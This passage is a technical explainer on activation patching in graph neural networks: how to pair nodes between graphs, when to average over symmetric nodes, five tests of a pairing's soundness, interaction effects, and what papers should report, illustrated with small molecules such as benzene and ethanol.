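Checking how far the average lies from natural activations is not a reliable safeguard. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) modified four language models by planting pathways that stay inactive on all the test prompts, so they knew which patches succeeded only through an unnatural route. On a pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying those patches, where 0.5 is chance, so if anything the misleading patches were closer to natural activations.

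The problem may be uncommon in ordinary networks. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units leaving their normal range. But that check can miss unusual combinations of normal values, and Liu and Chen did not test averages over symmetric nodes. Averaging the effects rather than the activations avoids the problem, because every run then uses an activation that some node really had.

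### What to report instead of an average

The experimenter can list the effects by corrupted node, give their range, or settle on one pairing by a fixed rule. With the sum readout, the results are:

| Report | Benzene, noised from pyridine | Ether's carbons, noised from ethanol |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | +8/3 at every atom | 0 at both |
| By corrupted node | nitrogen +8, its neighbours +4, the rest 0 | end carbon −3, middle carbon +3 |
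| Range | 0 to +8 at every atom | −3 to +3 at both |
| One fixed pairing | +8 at one atom, +4 at two, 0 at three | −3 at one, +3 at the other |

Listing the results by corrupted node is usually the best choice for single-node patches, because it takes the same runs as averaging and keeps every result.

The range is more practical for large sets of nodes, where a full list would be long. It shows that effects in the ether have opposite signs, but not how common each effect is. A range computed from a sample of pairings can also be too narrow. The nitrogen's vector is written into a given atom of benzene in only one pairing in six, so a random sample of ten would include no such pairing about 16% of the time.

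Choosing one pairing by a fixed rule makes the experiment repeatable. The corresponding method for networks puts each input into one standard form, and *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* describes this method as a frame of size one. The rule should use a standard numbering computed from the graphs, not file order. Even a standard numbering can't distinguish benzene's atoms, so which one comes first is arbitrary, and the +8 is not a property of that particular atom.

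### When the edit log settles the matter

If the experimenter made pyridine by changing atom 1 of benzene, only one of the 12 pairings matches what happened. Under that pairing, noising atoms 1 to 6 in order has effects of 8, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 4. Averaging over all 12 pairings gives every atom an effect of 8/3, which understates the effect at the changed atom by two-thirds and assigns an effect to three atoms that the change hasn't reached after one layer.

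According to *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026), group averaging cannot increase a predictor's expected squared error if symmetric inputs are equally likely and the correct answer respects the symmetry. The second condition fails here because the edit singles out one atom and the correct effects differ around the ring.

Averaging reports 8/3 for every atom, which gives a mean squared error of about 8.9, whereas the logged pairing gives 0. If the log is lost and all 12 pairings are equally likely, picking one at random gives an expected squared error of about 17.8. Averaging halves that, so it is a reasonable guess about a particular atom when nothing better is available.

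### Why a mean over all nodes is different

Orbit averaging fixes a node and averages over pairings, whereas the score that He and colleagues use fixes a pairing and averages over the graph's nodes. For a graph-level output, noising v under f∘g has the same effect as noising g(v) under f, because the automorphism g maps one patch to the other. Orbit averaging therefore gives the same result as averaging the effects of the nodes in v's orbit under a single pairing.

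In benzene, the orbit contains every atom, so averaging over the orbit is the same as averaging over all nodes, but in propane the two differ. Noising propane's three carbons with activations from ethanol, with each atom paired with itself, gives effects of 0, +4 and +6 along the chain. The two end carbons form one orbit and the middle carbon another, so orbit averaging gives +3 at each end and +4 in the middle. The mean over all nodes is 10/3, which contains no information about where the effects occur.

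The mean over nodes is the same for every equivalent pairing, since f∘g only rearranges the effects. It is therefore a sensible way to rank connections inside a network, as long as cancellation between nodes is not a concern. However, the mean can differ between pairings that are not equivalent. For ethanol noised from propanol, pairing the chains from the carbon end gives a mean effect of −4/3, while pairing them from the oxygen end gives +1. Orbit averaging doesn't remove this difference either, because ethanol without its hydrogens has no symmetry to average over.

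## How can a pairing be tested before its results are trusted?

Five tests can expose a faulty pairing, or a fault in the network or the code that looks like one. They are needed because averaging can't show which of two inequivalent pairings to trust. Researchers have published one of the five, the renumbering test, for graph networks, but they used it to check predictions rather than pairings. Only derivation and worked examples support using the other four in graph patching.

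### Renumbering the clean graph

This test patches a graph with activations from a copy of itself:

1. Shuffle the clean graph's node numbers, moving every feature and edge along with its node.
2. Run the network on the original and on the shuffled copy, and store the activations.
3. At each layer, patch the original's nodes one at a time, using the known shuffle to find each node's partner.
4. Repeat the patches with partners chosen by the matching method.

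In an equivariant network, every patch must have zero effect. This holds for any automorphism the matching method returns, because nodes in the same orbit have equal activations. If patching between the known partners has an effect, the network or the code depends on node order. If patching has an effect only between the partners the method chose, the error is in the matching method.

Suppose the shuffled file lists ethanol's atoms as c, b, a, and the method copies activations by row number. After layer 1, noising a raises the output by 6 and noising c lowers it by 6. Patching all the atoms at once would hide the error, because the two changes cancel. A highly symmetric test graph such as benzene would also hide it, because benzene's atoms all have the same activation and any pairing of benzene with itself passes the test.

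Some published networks fail this test. In *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*, Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026) examined GridSFM-Open, a model that predicts the lowest-cost way to run a power grid. Renumbering the connection points of a standard 14-point grid changed one prediction by about 30,000 times the paper's threshold.

To find the cause, they used activation patching with identity pairing, copying aligned activations from the original run into the renumbered run at successive depths. The fault was in the code that computes the input features. It used node numbers to assign plus and minus signs to the lines of the grid, so the renumbering flipped 13 of 25 signs. A copy of the model with random weights failed too, so the fault did not come from training.

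Adding the same numbers in a different order changes how a computer rounds them, so the measured effect is rarely exactly zero. Nair and colleagues allowed a difference of up to 0.00001 in any single value with 32-bit arithmetic. They reran borderline cases in 64-bit arithmetic, which shrank rounding errors but changed real discrepancies by at most 0.022%.

A shuffle can also cause a false alarm if it changes the input as well as the order of the nodes. In the seven-task network that He and colleagues studied, this happens if a program recomputes the position numbers from the new row order. It can also happen with random inputs. Nair and colleagues tested a network that draws separate random numbers for each node, and reusing the random seed without moving those numbers with their nodes changed the size of the network's answer in 36.4% of renumberings.

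Passing the renumbering test is only weak evidence that a pairing is sound. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, found that renumbering the nodes made a difference of exactly zero in a network that simulates fluid flow. When they planted ten faults, the test caught none of them, because none depended on node order. Pairing nodes by their activations also passes the test, even though it can erase real effects when the two graphs differ.

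### Patching every node at once

In the complete-swap test, the experimenter noises every node at one layer and compares the output with the corrupted run's. The two outputs must be equal if the pairing preserves all the edges and the later layers use only node activations and those edges.

With ethanol and propane under identity pairing, noising all three atoms after layer 1 gives 34, the same value as propane, so the pairing passes. Swapping the partners of a and b gives 33, so that pairing fails. A failure can also occur because a later layer uses the input features again, because bond types changed, or because a value is computed over the whole graph.

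The final node values should match as well as the total, which did not reveal the error when a pairing scrambled the benzene ring.

If the edges differ, a gap should remain, as it did for ethanol and dimethyl ether under identity pairing. Noising all of ethanol's atoms gives:

| Layer patched | Output | Gap from the ether's 48 | Differences at a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 44 | −4 | −3, +4, −5 |
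| After layer 1 | 46 | −2 | −2, +4, −4 |
| After layer 2 | 48 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The gap measures how much the remaining layers use the moved bond, so it disappears once no layers remain. The total understates the gap here because the differences at individual atoms partly cancel. Nodes without a partner also add to the gap.

The experimenter can check that the edges explain the whole gap by also giving the later layers the corrupted graph's edges. If every node in both graphs has a partner, the output must then match the corrupted graph's output exactly.

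A zero gap doesn't prove that the pairing matches the right nodes. Pairing the ether and ethanol by role leaves no gap, and all 12 bond-preserving pairings of benzene and pyridine pass.

### Recovering a known edit

In the planted-edit test, the experimenter edits some graphs, keeps a log of the edits, shuffles the node numbers and runs the matching method without the log. The score is the proportion of nodes that the method either pairs with their true partners or correctly leaves unpaired because they were inserted or deleted. The edits should resemble those in the real experiment in kind and number.

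In the earlier example, the experimenter made propanol by inserting a carbon between ethanol's b and c. Feature matching finds the right partner for two of ethanol's three atoms, and edit distance finds it for only one. Both also leave the wrong propanol atom unpaired. A low score means the method can't reliably recover the pairing after this kind of edit, so the experimenter should use the log or change the features or costs.

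*Aligning random graphs with a sub-tree similarity message-passing algorithm* (2021) shows that the best pairing method depends on how the pairing is scored. Choosing the most probable pairing as a whole gives the best chance of getting every node right, while choosing the most probable partner for each node separately gets the most nodes right on average but may assign the same partner to two nodes. The proportion of correctly paired nodes is therefore a suitable score for single-node patches, but a patch on a set of nodes needs every node in the set to be paired correctly.

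When a pairing is checked against a known answer, swaps between symmetric nodes count as correct only if a single symmetry of the graph accounts for the whole pairing. Suppose the planted edit turns benzene into pyridine, and the method pairs atoms 1 to 6 with 1′, 3′, 2′, 4′, 6′ and 5′. Checking each atom's orbit separately would give 6/6, because all six atoms are equivalent in benzene. But no single symmetry of the ring agrees with this pairing at more than four atoms, so the correct score is 4/6.

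*A Deep Generative Model for Reordering Adjacency Matrices* (2021) deals with the same problem by comparing the reordered graphs instead of the node orders, because different orders of a symmetric graph can give identical results.

Average accuracy can hide errors at the nodes that matter most. A method that pairs 38 of 40 atoms correctly scores 95%, but its two errors may be at the two atoms that the experimenter edited. Accuracy near the edits should therefore be reported separately.

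### Repeating the patch with near-optimal pairings

The sensitivity test repeats the patch with every pairing whose cost is close to the minimum, or with a sample of them. If the conclusion changes, it depends on a choice that the matching cost barely supports. For ethanol noised from propanol after layer 1, the effects are:

| Highest edit cost allowed | Pairings | Effect at a | Effect at b | Effect at c |
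|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the minimum) | 1 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 to +6 | −4 to 0 | −6 to 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 to +6 | −8 to 0 | −6 to 0 |

Across these eight pairings, the effect at a is never negative, and the effects at b and c are never positive. But each atom has no effect under at least one pairing, so a claim that a particular atom matters would not be secure. The pairing from the edit log has a cost of 4, so a narrower limit would exclude it. The limit should be fixed before patching, or the experimenter could choose one that makes the result look stable.

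Biologists who match protein networks use a related measure. *SANA* (2022) counts how often a pair of proteins recurs across independent, near-optimal alignments. *Topology-only Local Network Alignment, Part 2. DijSLA* (2026) uses the same count as a sign of confidence, and reports that high-quality alignments can differ substantially. In the eight pairings above, ethanol's oxygen pairs with propanol's oxygen five times, while node *a* pairs with no single node more than three times.

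Recurrence shows only that a pair suits the cost function, so wrong pairs will also recur if the cost function favours them. *Auditing Bayesian Graph Alignment* (2026) recommends checking that both the matching score and the quantity the application uses have settled. In activation patching, that quantity is the effect of the patch.

### Shuffling partners of the same type

A control test compares the chosen pairing with random pairings that match the same types of node. The experimenter keeps the same source nodes but shuffles which destination each one supplies, for example by exchanging carbons only with carbons.

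*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used a similar control on language models that continue patterns such as ABA. Given a one-example prompt, Gemma 2-2B was right 16.5% of the time. Copying in the activations of one group of attention heads from a matching ten-example prompt raised this to 70.5%. Copying them from a prompt with the same rule but entirely different words raised it to 54.0%, so most of the benefit did not depend on the particular words. In Llama 3.1-8B, copying from either prompt gave 83.0%.

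If patching with shuffled carbons has the same effect as patching with the chosen ones, the effect comes from something the carbons share, so it can't support a claim about a particular pair of atoms.

How close the patched output comes to the source run's output is a better measure of a pairing than the size of the effect, because a good pairing often matches similar nodes and so changes little. Under the edit log, for example, noising node a from propanol has no effect, while the average over propanol's three carbons is +3. With ethanol and propane, the true pairing and its mirror image both give propane's output of 34, while the other four arrangements give 33.

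Even this measure fails if most of the difference lies in an unpaired node. Noising all of ethanol's atoms from propanol using the edit log's pairing gives 40, while propanol itself gives 60. Four of the five other ways to pair the carbons come closer to 60, although all five are wrong.

The shuffles shouldn't be too restricted either. If they exchange only nodes whose surroundings match to a depth of k steps, all the pairings give identical node patches up to layer k in a message-passing network, so the control can't distinguish between the pairings in those layers.

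### What the tests cannot settle

A pairing can pass all five tests and still be unsuited to the question. For example, identity pairing of ethanol and dimethyl ether follows the edit log exactly, but studying the end of the chain requires role pairing, which reverses the sign of the effect at c.

Nor do the tests remove interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the noising effect of a component combines the effect found by denoising with an interaction between the component and the rest of the network. With M as the output measure, four runs are enough to calculate it:

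interaction = M(clean) − M(noised) − M(denoised) + M(corrupted)

The formula also applies to nodes. In one example, benzene is the clean graph, pyridine is the corrupted graph, and the output is max(0, total − 100). Benzene gives 0 and pyridine gives 12. Copying the nitrogen's layer-1 value into benzene gives 4, and replacing it in pyridine with benzene's value also gives 4. The interaction is 0 − 4 − 4 + 12 = 4. Patching the same atom therefore changes the output by 4 in benzene and by 8 in pyridine, even with a perfect pairing.

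These interactions can be large in language models. On a task where GPT-2 small has to name the right person, one attention head had a denoising effect of 2.575. An interaction of −2.281 reduced its noising effect to 0.294, and the head fell from first to twelfth in the ranking.

Sets of components also interact, which is why corrupting all of the model's attention heads did less damage than corrupting only the 26 in the known circuit. Corrupting those 26 lowered the output measure by 4.75 and corrupting the other 118 lowered it by 1.44, but an interaction of −2.52 between the two groups more than offset the 1.44. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) evaluates sets of heads jointly, so its scores include these interactions, but a joint score can't be divided among the individual heads.

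Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the size of an interaction is limited by how much the component changes, how much the rest of the network changes, and how sharply the output curves. The rankings from noising and denoising correlated at 0.996 when the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, but the correlation fell as low as 0.10 when the prompts were less similar. In graphs, interactions should therefore stay small when the edits are small, but they can be larger when the paired nodes are very different.

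### What a paper should report

The most useful thing to publish is the pairing itself, as a list of node pairs for every pair of graphs. A description of the algorithm is not enough, because a solver may break ties by file order. To let others reproduce the patches and judge the pairing, a paper also needs to include:

- both graphs with permanent node labels, and the edit log if there is one;
- the matching rule, with its features, costs, software version, random seed and time limit, and whether the solver proved its answer optimal;
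- the number of tied pairings, the symmetric nodes, and any averaging;
- the treatment of unpaired nodes and edges, with results for an unpatched run that treats them the same way;
- any positional encodings or random inputs, and the numerical precision;
- the layer, the direction of patching and the output measure, with raw outputs for the clean, corrupted and patched runs;
- the rule for excluding graph pairs, and the number left.

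The last item matters because filters can remove nearly all the pairs. In one of Wessel's conditions, only four pairs of prompts remained after filtering. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends storing results in a table with one row per experiment and one column per output measure. For graphs, the table also needs columns for the source and destination nodes.

The tests need documentation too. Li and colleagues keep a card for each test that records the transformation, the conditions it requires, how to map the outputs back, the tolerance and its justification, the exclusions, and what a failure could mean. A test can fail simply because its conditions aren't met. For example, a network that learns a separate vector for each numbered road junction is supposed to depend on the numbering, so a failed renumbering test would not count against its pairing.
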